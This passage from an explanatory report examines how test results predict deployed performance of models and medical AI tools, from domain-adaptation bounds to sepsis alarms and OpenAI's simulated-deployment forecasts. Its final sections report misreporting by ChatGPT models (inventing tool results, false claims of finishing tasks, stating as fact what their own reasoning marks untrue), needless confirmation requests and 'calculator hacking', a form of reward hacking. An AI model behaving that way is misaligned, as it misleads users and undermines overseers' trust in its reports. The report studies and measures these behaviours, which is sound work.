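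For an agent with a million uses a day, one percentage point is 10,000 failures a day. To reduce the uncertainty to one failure a day, the developers would have to cut the untested share to one use in a million, or find other evidence of how the agent behaves in untested situations. For example, if they could show that its fallback works in at least nine out of ten of those situations, the range would shrink to a tenth of a percentage point.

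Developers can't list the kinds of situation they have never seen, but they can estimate what share of live use these make up. One method is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised during his wartime codebreaking and his colleague I. J. Good published in 1953. It requires a random sample of live use, sorted into kinds of situation. The number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations, estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind.

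If a hospital robot has met 10,000 obstructions, and 37 kinds appeared only once, the estimated chance that the next obstruction will be of a new kind is 0.37%. This estimate comes from picking one of the 10,000 at random and treating it as the next obstruction. Its kind is missing from the other 9,999 only if it was the sole example, which is true of 37 in 10,000.

The 0.37% might consist of one fairly common kind or thousands of rare ones, and the estimate doesn't measure how dangerous they are. It also depends heavily on what counts as a kind. The estimate will be zero if the engineers sort obstructions into "bed", "trolley", "person" and "other", because no kind will appear only once, and 100% if they record the exact position of every object, because no two observations will match. Similarly, nearly all requests to a language-model agent look familiar when sorted by topic and new when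 sorted by wording. The most useful division would group situations in which the system fails equally often, since the transport formula needs such groups too. But to define those groups, the engineers would already have to understand what makes the system fail.

The sample must also be random, which rules out staged trials and logs from day shifts alone. A single event that affects many observations also distorts the count. If a burst pipe blocks forty trips in an hour, the log will contain forty cases of that kind, although the pipe burst only once and the next surprise of that sort may be quite different.

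### A bound on error in a new domain

Learning theory offers a guarantee that does not require anyone to divide live use into kinds. The usual guarantees for classifiers assume that the test examples come from the same distribution as later ones, and *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) explains that the inequality behind them fails when the domain changes. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a replacement:

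error in the new domain ≤ error in the old domain + ½ × divergence + λ

Ordinary testing measures the error in the old domain. The divergence measures how much the inputs in the two domains differ in ways that classifiers of a given type can detect. Any two such classifiers disagree on some fraction of the inputs in each domain, and the divergence is twice the largest difference between those two fractions for any pair, so it lies between 0 and 2. Engineers can estimate it without knowing any right answers. In practice, they approximate it by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, since the better this works, the larger the divergence.

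The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors in the two domains that any single classifier of that type can achieve. It accounts for concept shift. Suppose the inputs are the same in both domains but every right answer is reversed. A classifier that is perfect in the old domain then gets everything wrong in the new one, although its old error and the divergence are both zero. The bound still holds because every classifier's errors in the two domains add up to 1, which makes λ equal to 1.

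The inequality is correct, but a team can rarely use it to certify a model. Calculating λ requires correct answers from the new domain, and a team with enough of them could measure its model's error there directly. Ben-David and colleagues assume that λ is small, which is reasonable for spam filters, since most users agree on what spam is. But *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) stresses that making the inputs more alike may not be enough if no single classifier does well in both domains.

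The divergence is also pessimistic, because it includes differences that don't affect the model. If new cameras give every image a faint tint, a flexible type of classifier can separate old images from new ones perfectly. The divergence is then 2, and the bound allows an error of 100% even if the tint doesn't affect how well the model detects pedestrians.

Estimating the divergence from samples adds the term 4√((2d ln 2m + ln(2/δ))/m) to the bound. Here m is the number of inputs from each domain, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how complex the classifiers are. If d is 1,000 and m is one million, this term alone is 0.68 at 95% confidence. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 7.5 billion inputs from each domain, and large neural networks have a d far higher than 1,000.

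### Equal scores, different behaviour

The bound covers every classifier of a given type, including any that perform badly after the change. This caution is reasonable even for models that all did well on the same test, because they can perform very differently under other conditions.

Two epidemic models can fit the same early case numbers but predict very different peaks. In one model, each infected person infects 0.2 others a day and stays infectious for ten days. In another, each infects 1.1 others a day but is infectious for only one day. Both predict that infections will at first grow by about 10% a day, so a forecaster cannot use early case numbers to choose between them. But under the standard equations, 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the first model and only 0.4% in the second.

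*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses these equations to introduce a general problem. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that set the model's starting point, then determine which one it returns.

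Researchers trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed. On the standard test, ImageNet, the 50 models averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, average accuracy fell to 19.7%, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The models' scores on the standard test did not predict which of them would be most accurate on the pixelated images.

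The models' accuracies varied much less on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in varied positions and settings. The standard deviation there was only 0.2 points around an average of 26%. However, the models made different mistakes, and any two disagreed on about half the images, compared with a quarter of the ImageNet images of the same classes of object. A larger classifier, first trained on 300 million other images, was more accurate on all these tests, but its versions still varied more under stress than on the standard test.

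D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in models that detect eye disease, whose accuracy differed more from model to model on images from a type of camera absent from training. They also built 1,000 genetic predictors of eye pressure that performed about equally well for British people. A predictor's performance in that group correlated only weakly (0.14) with its performance for other people.

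Underspecification differs from a flaw in the data that pushes every model the same way. In one cited case, a model for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. Training on those images would push any model toward using the ink, because doing so improved the test score. An underspecified procedure, by contrast, might produce a sound model in one training run and a fragile one in the next, from the same data. If a company retrains its model after a stress test, the old result may not apply to the new model, even if both models get the same standard test score.

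D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for each behaviour an application requires. Such tests would have exposed the fragile image classifiers, but only if someone had thought to include pixelated images.

### Does a better test score predict better performance elsewhere?

Other experiments suggested that ordinary test scores predict performance in new conditions well. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared more than 3,000 models on familiar and shifted data, including a remake of the ImageNet test, satellite images from later years and wildlife photographs from cameras in new places. Accuracy usually fell on the shifted data, but by a predictable amount. When Miller and colleagues plotted each model's two accuracies against each other on a suitable scale, the points lay close to a straight line. Familiar accuracy explained 99.6% of the variation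 between models on the ImageNet remake and 98.4% on the satellite images. For the wildlife photographs, it explained 88% among models with earlier training on ImageNet and 54% among the rest.

This is consistent with the experiment with 50 seeds, because Miller and colleagues compared models whose accuracies ranged widely, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models that were almost tied. A line can correctly predict that a model with 90% accuracy will beat one with 60% on new data, but it may not predict which of 50 models with 76% accuracy will do best.

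The line also has to be fitted separately for each shift. Predicting how far accuracy will fall therefore requires correct answers from the new conditions, so that at least some models can be scored. An alternative is to measure how often pairs of models agree, which requires no correct answers. According to *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), agreement tracks accuracy almost perfectly in some cases. But when the training data contain misleading cues, agreement is higher than accuracy, so a forecast based on it would be too optimistic. This method also needs inputs from the new conditions, which are unavailable if nobody has anticipated those conditions.

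Miller and colleagues themselves reported exceptions. The clearest was in detecting tumours in images of tissue. Models that were 95% accurate on tissue from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% on tissue from a new hospital.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found that as training continued on the same tissue images, accuracy tended to rise for the familiar hospitals and fall for the new one. They also found inverse relationships in four of five other datasets. They argue that earlier studies missed these relationships because of how those studies chose models. When Teney and colleagues kept only models with the same amount of training and plotted them all together, the inverse pattern disappeared from their own results.

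A cue that helps in one place and misleads in another can produce such a pattern. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, gives the example of a model that learns from photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. The more it relies on the background, the better it does on similar photographs and the worse it does on a cow in the desert. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that mislabelled training examples combined with many irrelevant features can also be enough to turn the correlation negative.

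The dispute is now largely about what shifted data should contain. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) worked out which shifts would expose a model's reliance on misleading cues, and proved that accuracy on the line disappears under those shifts. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined still showed the line, so they concluded that these benchmarks do not test what they are supposed to. In effect, the misleading cues still work in the shifted data. Their conclusion follows if benchmarks are meant to expose misleading cues, but it does not settle how often such shifts occur in live use. If they are rare, the benchmarks that show the line may be the more realistic ones.

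In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later found the harmful shifts inside the existing benchmarks. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and used an algorithm to search the shifted data for examples on which the models that were more accurate on familiar data did worse. For chest X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital system, the correlation between the models' accuracy on familiar and shifted data was +0.86 overall but −0.60 in a subset of 55,000 of the 71,433 images. The gains on the remaining images were large enough to hide the losses.

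Since the algorithm was searching for subsets with a negative correlation, it might have found some by chance. Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by selecting the images with one group of models and checking the result with another. Random subsets of the same size kept the positive correlation, so the pattern is probably real, but its extent varies. In a benchmark where models must recognise objects in sketches, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained only 6% of the images.

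Together, these results support using accuracy under familiar conditions to choose between models when one is clearly better, the new mix of cases is not very different, and only average accuracy matters. They give much less reason to expect the chosen model to be better for a particular group of cases. With the X-rays, the model with the best average accuracy could be a poor choice for most of the patients.

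### From models to whole systems

A better model improves a decision architecture only if it also changes what the system does. *From Proxy Learning to Driving Decisions* (Wu, 2026) studies a driving program that predicts how a scene will develop, scores a set of possible paths and takes the one with the highest score. Training reduced the prediction error from 0.705 to 0.530, but the average quality of the chosen paths went from 0.963 to 0.961. Wu expresses the change in quality as the share of scenes in which the program switches to another path, multiplied by the average gain per switch. Better predictions therefore don't help if the program still chooses the same path, and they do harm if the switches make the path worse on average. Another version of the program seemed to improve driving on 512 scenes, but on 2,048 scenes and on the full set, the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

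*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents' success carries over between scientific fields. The agents had to run the code behind published papers and reproduce the results. Twelve agents averaged 94% on 39 tasks from computer science, medicine and the social sciences, and 91% on 19 other tasks, mostly from engineering, physics and economics.

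That is encouraging, but 19 tasks are few. An agent that solved 17 of them could have a true success rate anywhere from 69% to 97%. The two scores were also almost uncorrelated across the twelve agents, which is unsurprising when every agent scored near the maximum and a single task is worth five percentage points. The researchers also removed five tasks after finding errors in them while examining the agents' failures. Removing these tasks was sensible, but checking only failures at that stage tends to raise the scores.

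Changing the software around the model had a much larger effect than changing the field. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the 39 tasks with Codex CLI, a widely used program for running agents, but only 51.3% with another, CORE-Agent, at the same setting. Nadgir and colleagues also found that 20 tasks in the original benchmark allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from an existing file. An agent that takes such shortcuts will do worse in live use, where the answer isn't already in a file.

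A change of language can matter more than a change of field. In *BabelArena* (2026), a test of agents in many languages, performance generally fell in languages with less training text and other resources. Claude Opus 4.8 still completed the most tasks in all three groups of languages, much as the line would predict, but GPT-5.6 Terra was the most consistent at staying in the user's language.

*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) found larger differences within single models. On XCOPA, a test of everyday reasoning, Qwen3 scored 99% in its best language and 33% in its worst. Training for particular languages did not prevent such gaps. Sarvam-M, which specialises in Indian languages, had the largest advantage in English of the models in the study.

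Each XCOPA question has two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. A score of 33% suggests that some answers were missing or unreadable. Elsewhere in the same study, a model scored poorly because the program that extracted its answers could not read them. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised its measured accuracy 26-fold, while its accuracy on readable answers barely changed. For someone comparing models, the low score was a measurement error. But if a live system used the same program, its users would not get the unreadable answers either, so the failures would be real.

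## What happened when medical decision tools met ordinary clinics and patients?

Medical researchers often test a tool twice, first on stored records or written cases and later in the clinics where people use it. Comparing the results shows what the first test left out. External validation means testing a tool on patients from outside the developers' own data.

### The Epic sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, the health-records company Epic Systems released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Researchers measure such a model by the chance that it gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5, and Epic reported values between 0.76 and 0.83.

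In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested a widely used sepsis alarm on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its area under the curve, a measure of how well it separated patients with sepsis from those without, was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The alarm went off for 18% of all patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis.

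Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest some reasons for the gap. Epic had compared the model's scores with labels that did not follow clinical criteria for sepsis. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alarm that follows the order can score well on old records without giving the doctor new information. Results also varied widely between hospitals. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, scores in external validations of the first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

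Epic released a second version in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a different type of model, which learns from a clinical definition of sepsis and from each hospital's own records. Wong and colleagues followed it through 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, right after each had switched it on:

| Health system | Accuracy (0.5 is guessing) | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases that began too early to score |
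|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version performed better than the old one everywhere, and Epic's own tests, which gave 0.83 to 0.86, now predicted live performance fairly well. But a hospital still could not rely on another's alert threshold. To catch the same share of cases, Michigan had to raise an alert at a score of 14 and Emory at 37. At Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed many more cases.

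The last column shows another difference. The model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour until a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who already had sepsis by then. At Michigan, the alarm caught 60% of the 70% of sepsis cases that remained, or about 42% of all cases. That figure depends as much on how quickly a hospital's laboratory works as on the model.

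Staff also had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within 12 hours. Nobody has yet shown whether the new version saves lives, and Wong and colleagues' study was not designed to measure that.

External validation is harder once a tool is in use. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the researchers identified sepsis partly by those orders, so the alerts could make the tool look more accurate than it was. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates had not changed after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind unlikely. Running a model silently, with its scores recorded but hidden from staff, avoids the problem. The four health systems could not run both versions silently at once because their staff relied on the alerts.

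The wide variation between hospitals supports the title of a 2023 paper by Van Calster and colleagues, *There Is No Such Thing as a Validated Prediction Model*. A validation result is specific to the place and period in which the model was tested. Many hospitals nevertheless install such models without checking them on their own patients, and in August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the first version of Epic's model.

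### Retinal screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and Thailand has too few eye specialists to examine everyone at risk. Google developed a model to detect this damage in photographs of the retina. In 2019, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues tested it on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. The model detected 97% of the cases that needed referral, compared with 74% for human graders, and raised only slightly more false alarms than they did.

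The photographs in that test were all good enough to grade. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues, most of them at Google, then watched nurses use the system in 11 Thai clinics. The system rejected 21% of the first 1,838 photographs as ungradable. Nurses often worked in rooms they could not darken properly, and slow internet connections delayed the results. The study's rules sent patients with rejected photographs to a specialist, which could mean a long journey for someone with healthy eyes, so some nurses discouraged patients from taking part.

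The model's accuracy on usable photographs held up much better. In a study of 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites, published in 2022, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues found that it detected 91% of sight-threatening cases. Retina specialists who checked the same photographs detected 85%, with about as many false alarms. In 2024, Google licensed the model to companies in Thailand and India. The 2019 test had accurately predicted how the model would read a clear photograph, but it gave no indication of how often a nurse could take one or how a rejection would affect the patient.

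### Language models and the public

Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford ran a randomised study in which members of the public read doctor-written descriptions of a medical situation and tried to work out what was wrong, some with a language model and some without. No nurse or doctor was involved in these attempts. *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) analyses the result. When the models received the descriptions directly, they named the right condition 95% of the time. People who used the models did so 34% of the time, no better than people without a model.

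Raman and colleagues divide the difference of 61 percentage points into three losses. Incomplete or imprecise descriptions of symptoms account for 12 points. For example, a doctor describing a hypothetical man with appendicitis would mention that the pain began near the navel and moved to the lower right, but the man types only that his stomach has hurt since yesterday. Another 19 points are lost because the model has to get the missing details through conversation, a task the test had not included. The remaining 30 points, about half the total, are lost between the model's answer and the person's own conclusion. The model may mention appendicitis, and the man may still decide that it is probably something he ate.

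The split depends on the order in which one removes the differences, because a vague description does more harm in a bad conversation than in a good one. It is still useful for judging a popular remedy, testing medical chatbots on simulated patients, which are usually other language models. Even if these simulated patients reproduced real people's descriptions and conversations perfectly, a test that scored the chatbot's answers would have predicted a success rate of 64% by Raman and colleagues' figures, nearly twice what people achieved.

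If a tester also asks the simulated patient to name the condition at the end, a language model that has just received the right answer is likely to repeat it, whereas the man with the stomach ache may not. Raman and colleagues go further and say that no benchmark can simulate how people act on advice. That seems too strong, because developers could fit a simulation to observations of real users. But they would need to collect those observations first, and check the simulation against new ones whenever the chatbot or its users changed.

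Later models may ask better questions, which would reduce the first two losses. The third depends mostly on the person reading the answer and partly on how the model presents it.

### Breast screening in Sweden

In ordinary breast screening in Sweden, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, as Lund University explains, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them to look at. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that early results showed 44% less reading work for radiologists and 29% more cancers detected.

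Detecting more cancers is not necessarily good, because some small ones would never have caused harm. A stricter test is to count interval cancers, which are those that screening missed and that were found before the next round or within two years. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, counted them for the whole trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without the software. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it.

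These rates correspond to about 82 and 93 women. The reduction is 12%, but with so few cases the true effect could range from about a third fewer missed cancers to nearly a fifth more. The trial therefore gives good evidence that the new arrangement is not much worse than two radiologists, and weak evidence that it misses fewer cancers. The medical reference service epocrates reports that both groups had a specificity of 98.5%, so women without cancer were no more likely to get a false alarm.

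For a screening programme short of radiologists, equal safety with much less work is a clear success. The trial measured this directly by comparing two complete arrangements of software, sorting rules and readers in the programme that would use them. Researchers testing the software alone would have had to assume how a radiologist reads a scan after seeing the software's marks.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

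Penda Health runs a chain of primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to a language model as she types. A green mark means the model flagged no problems, a yellow mark comes with advice, and a red mark opens a warning that she must acknowledge but can then ignore.

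*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda's quality team reviewed 100 answers from an earlier version of the tool and found none unsafe and 85 good or outstanding. But in the clinics, officers had to click a button to get advice. They used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often disregarded correct advice.

Penda made the new version run automatically and tested it heavily before release. These tests revealed several problems that had little to do with medical knowledge. For example, the first design gave its advice when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Other problems appeared only in live use. When many officers were working at once, the answers came too slowly to be useful, so Penda rewrote the software to return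 them in under three seconds on average.

Even then, officers who saw the red warnings resolved only slightly more of the problems than officers for whom Penda ran the tool without showing its warnings. In response, Penda appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and told each officer how she compared with the others, and officers began to act on the warnings more often.

The study covered 39,849 visits, with about half the officers in each clinic using AI Consult. Independent doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each visit came from. They found 16% fewer errors of diagnosis and 13% fewer errors of treatment in the group with the tool. Ratings by language models showed larger reductions, of 19% and 22%, so an evaluation that relied on them alone would have overstated the benefit. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, paid for the study and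 took part in the analysis.

A tool that prompts officers to write more can reduce errors in the notes without improving care. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues therefore measured patient outcomes in a randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group.

After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the result was compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. Before adjustment, the odds were higher with the tool, probably because the groups had very different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% in the other. The transport formula addresses this problem, which arose here in a randomised trial because the researchers had assigned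 officers rather than patients to the groups.

The trial had 9,691 patients. If 16% fewer diagnostic errors led to 16% fewer treatment failures, a trial would need about 55,000 patients by the standard formula to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. It would need even more because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results. For deaths and hospital admissions, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients.

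A trial of this size could easily miss a benefit that occurs once in several thousand visits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, credits AI Consult with helping her catch a baby's heart defect in 2026, well after the trial had ended. A specialist later confirmed the diagnosis, though one case can't establish how often the tool helps.

The trial also shows that much of the tool's potential benefit was lost because officers, like the Oxford participants, often received good advice without fully acting on it. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of them to be safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%, and the experts considered the officer's decision justified in just 28%. Unlike in the earlier study, the researchers had added no incentives to use the tool.

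AI Consult has so far improved records and, according to expert raters, diagnoses and treatment plans. It also saved about 15 cents per patient on antibiotics and used 4 cents' worth of computing. Agweyu and colleagues found no sign that it harmed anyone, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. It is still unclear whether patients recover more often because of it, and the answer may differ for newer models, since the trial used GPT-4o.

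### Microsoft's simulated cases

Some of the medical systems with the most impressive test results have no results from real clinics yet. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several simulated doctors discuss a case, ask for information, order tests and settle on a diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for doctors using reference works and 22% for doctors without them. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

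This is a much better test than a written question that supplies all the facts, because the system has to choose what to ask. It also answers the suspicion that the system can handle only the rare diseases that journals tend to publish. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) had reported up to 85% for an earlier version, but only on the journal cases.

The comparison with doctors is less informative than it looks. Park (2026), in the Korean outlet iNews24, reports the objection that the doctors were generalists, whereas hospitals give cases this difficult to specialists or teams. This objection is weaker for the emergency cases. A more general limit is that the simulation draws its answers from a written record, so no patient forgets when the pain started, and results come back as soon as the system orders a test.

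Microsoft has arranged a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors who see the patients independently. In late October, EconoTimes described the study as planned, with no start date, while Park reported that it had begun. No results have been published. The study would test whether the system can work from what patients actually tell it, the difficulty that accounts for the first two losses in the Oxford study. It would not show whether anyone makes better decisions after hearing the system's diagnosis.

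### What separated the successes from the failures

Giving clinicians the final say does not explain the difference in these tools' results. Like AI Consult, the first Epic alarm only advised clinicians, but it failed. AI Consult's best-supported benefit is in the clinical notes.

The quality of the inputs explains more. Swedish mammograms come from trained staff using standard equipment, so the software received much the same kind of image in live use as in development. The Thai photographs and the Oxford participants' descriptions were worse than the test material, and the Epic model relied on antibiotic orders that came too late to be useful.

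The tools also differed in how much they relied on people to act on their output. In Sweden, the risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram, which saved work whether or not they paid attention to the marks. The other tools depended on a busy doctor, a clinical officer or a worried patient choosing to act. Where people often don't act, a more accurate model will add little.

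Both explanations fit the cases, but half a dozen tools are too few to prove either, and these tools became well known partly because of their results. The verdicts also depend on which outcome researchers measured. AI Consult would count as a disappointment if judged only by the treatment failures that Agweyu and colleagues measured, but as a triumph if judged only by Korom and colleagues' ratings.

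Changes to a single tool are better evidence, because more stays the same. The second Epic model did better than the first on the same patients, but Epic had changed the type of model, the definition of sepsis and the use of local records all at once. At Penda, the reduction in errors grew after the coaching began, which suggests the coaching helped. But Penda had also fixed the slow responses and adjusted the warnings the month before, so some of the improvement may have come from those changes.

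## How well do tests forecast what deployed language models do?

In the Thai retina study, the test photographs were clearer than many that nurses could take in the clinics. A company that already runs a chatbot can reduce this kind of mismatch, because it has records of what people typed to the previous model.

For most tests before a release, testers write prompts by hand, have a model generate them, or select real conversations in which an earlier model misbehaved. Testers can learn from these prompts how a model behaves in difficult situations, but not how often it will misbehave after release. A model that fails on 10% of the prompts might fail in one in a thousand ordinary conversations, or one in a million.

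In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested a method that OpenAI uses to forecast the rate itself, then compared its forecasts with what happened in live use (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*).

### Replaying real conversations

Suppose GPT-5.4 is about to replace GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT. After software removes identifying details, researchers draw a random sample of messages that users sent to GPT-5.2. They keep each conversation up to the sampled message, delete the rest, and have GPT-5.4 write the next reply. If a user had spent five messages planning a trip and then asked what it would cost, GPT-5.4 would receive the five earlier exchanges, including GPT-5.2's answers, and write only the reply about the cost.

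Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades the new replies, using separate instructions for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast. An automated audit also searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet listed, and the researchers add any important ones to the list. They then freeze the forecasts and the grading instructions. Once GPT-5.4 is in use, they apply the same instructions to a sample of its real conversations and compare the share flagged with the forecast.

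Because the sample is random, it includes odd requests that no tester would have thought of. The replayed conversations also look real to the model, which classified them as tests about as rarely as it did real ones.

Williams and colleagues studied four releases of ChatGPT's reasoning models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate speech or help with violent crime, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. They made 60 forecasts, one for each kind of misbehaviour at each of the three changes of model.

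The 40 forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers filed forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Nobody could have fitted the new forecasts to the results, but they came too late to inform the release decision.

### Forecasts and outcomes

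To predict which kinds of misbehaviour would become more common after a release, OpenAI already gave the old and new models the same difficult prompts and compared how often each failed. In 13 cases covered by these prompts, the rate of misbehaviour in deployment rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%).

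Thirteen cases is a small sample, and some of the cases are closely related. The simulation was right and the prompts wrong in five cases, but three of those five concerned extremist content. No model had failed any of the difficult prompts about extremism, so those prompts could not signal a change. Without the extremism cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the prompts in 7. The simulation is probably better at predicting direction, but by less than the headline percentages suggest.

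Across all 60 forecasts, the correlation between forecast and live rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where going from 5 to 10 counts as much as going from 50 to 100. Much of this correlation arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88, and using GPT-5.2's rates unchanged as the forecast gives 0.87.

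Williams and colleagues had planned a direct comparison with that simple assumption, "same rate as last time", and the simulation did not beat it overall (p = 0.66). Some of the individual forecasts show why:

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
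| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Presenting as fact what its own reasoning marks as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using a web browser as a calculator | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation's forecast in the first row is impressive, because the old rate could not have shown that false reports about tools would triple. But where rates changed little, the simulation often added errors. Its forecast was closer to the actual new rate than the old rate was for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only 3 of the other 9.

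Developers can identify those 11 only after the release. Before then, they need to know whether to believe a forecast of a large change. The simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5-fold from GPT-5.2's live rate in eight of the 20 categories. The live rate moved in the forecast direction in five of those eight.

Comparing two simulations works better, because errors common to both cancel out. When the researchers replayed conversations with GPT-5.2, the harassment rate was 38, although the live rate was 56. Compared with the replayed rate, the forecast of 37 for GPT-5.4 meant almost no change, which was close to what happened. Williams and colleagues used such comparisons to predict whether a rate would rise or fall.

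OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so a forecast of 15 might mean a true rate of 10. Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were off by more than a factor of two, and these larger errors are more worrying because all five forecasts were too low.

The researchers filed their forecasts and tests in advance (pre-registration), which made some awkward details visible. A copying error in the April filing gave one old rate as 74 instead of 268, which made the simulation look better than it was. The researchers corrected this and another mistake that had put the difficult prompts at a disadvantage in forecasting exact rates. After both corrections, the simulation still beat the prompts (p = 0.047), but the forecasts from before the release had not clearly done so (p = 0.13).

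### The calculator error

The worst forecast was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched for something. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a good score in training without doing what the developers wanted. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT during the period. They found it when they later ran their audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could have caught it before release.

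The habit was three times as common with GPT-5.4 as with GPT-5.2, although the simulation had forecast that it would almost disappear. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast rate.

Errors like this have two possible sources. Users may ask the new model different things, or the model may behave differently in the simulation than in ChatGPT even when users ask the same things. To separate them, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Users' requests are then the right ones by construction, so any remaining gap from the live rate comes from the simulation. They also compared this replay with the original forecast, which used GPT-5.2's conversations. The model and the simulation are the same in both, so that gap comes from the change in conversations. The two ratios multiply to give the total error:

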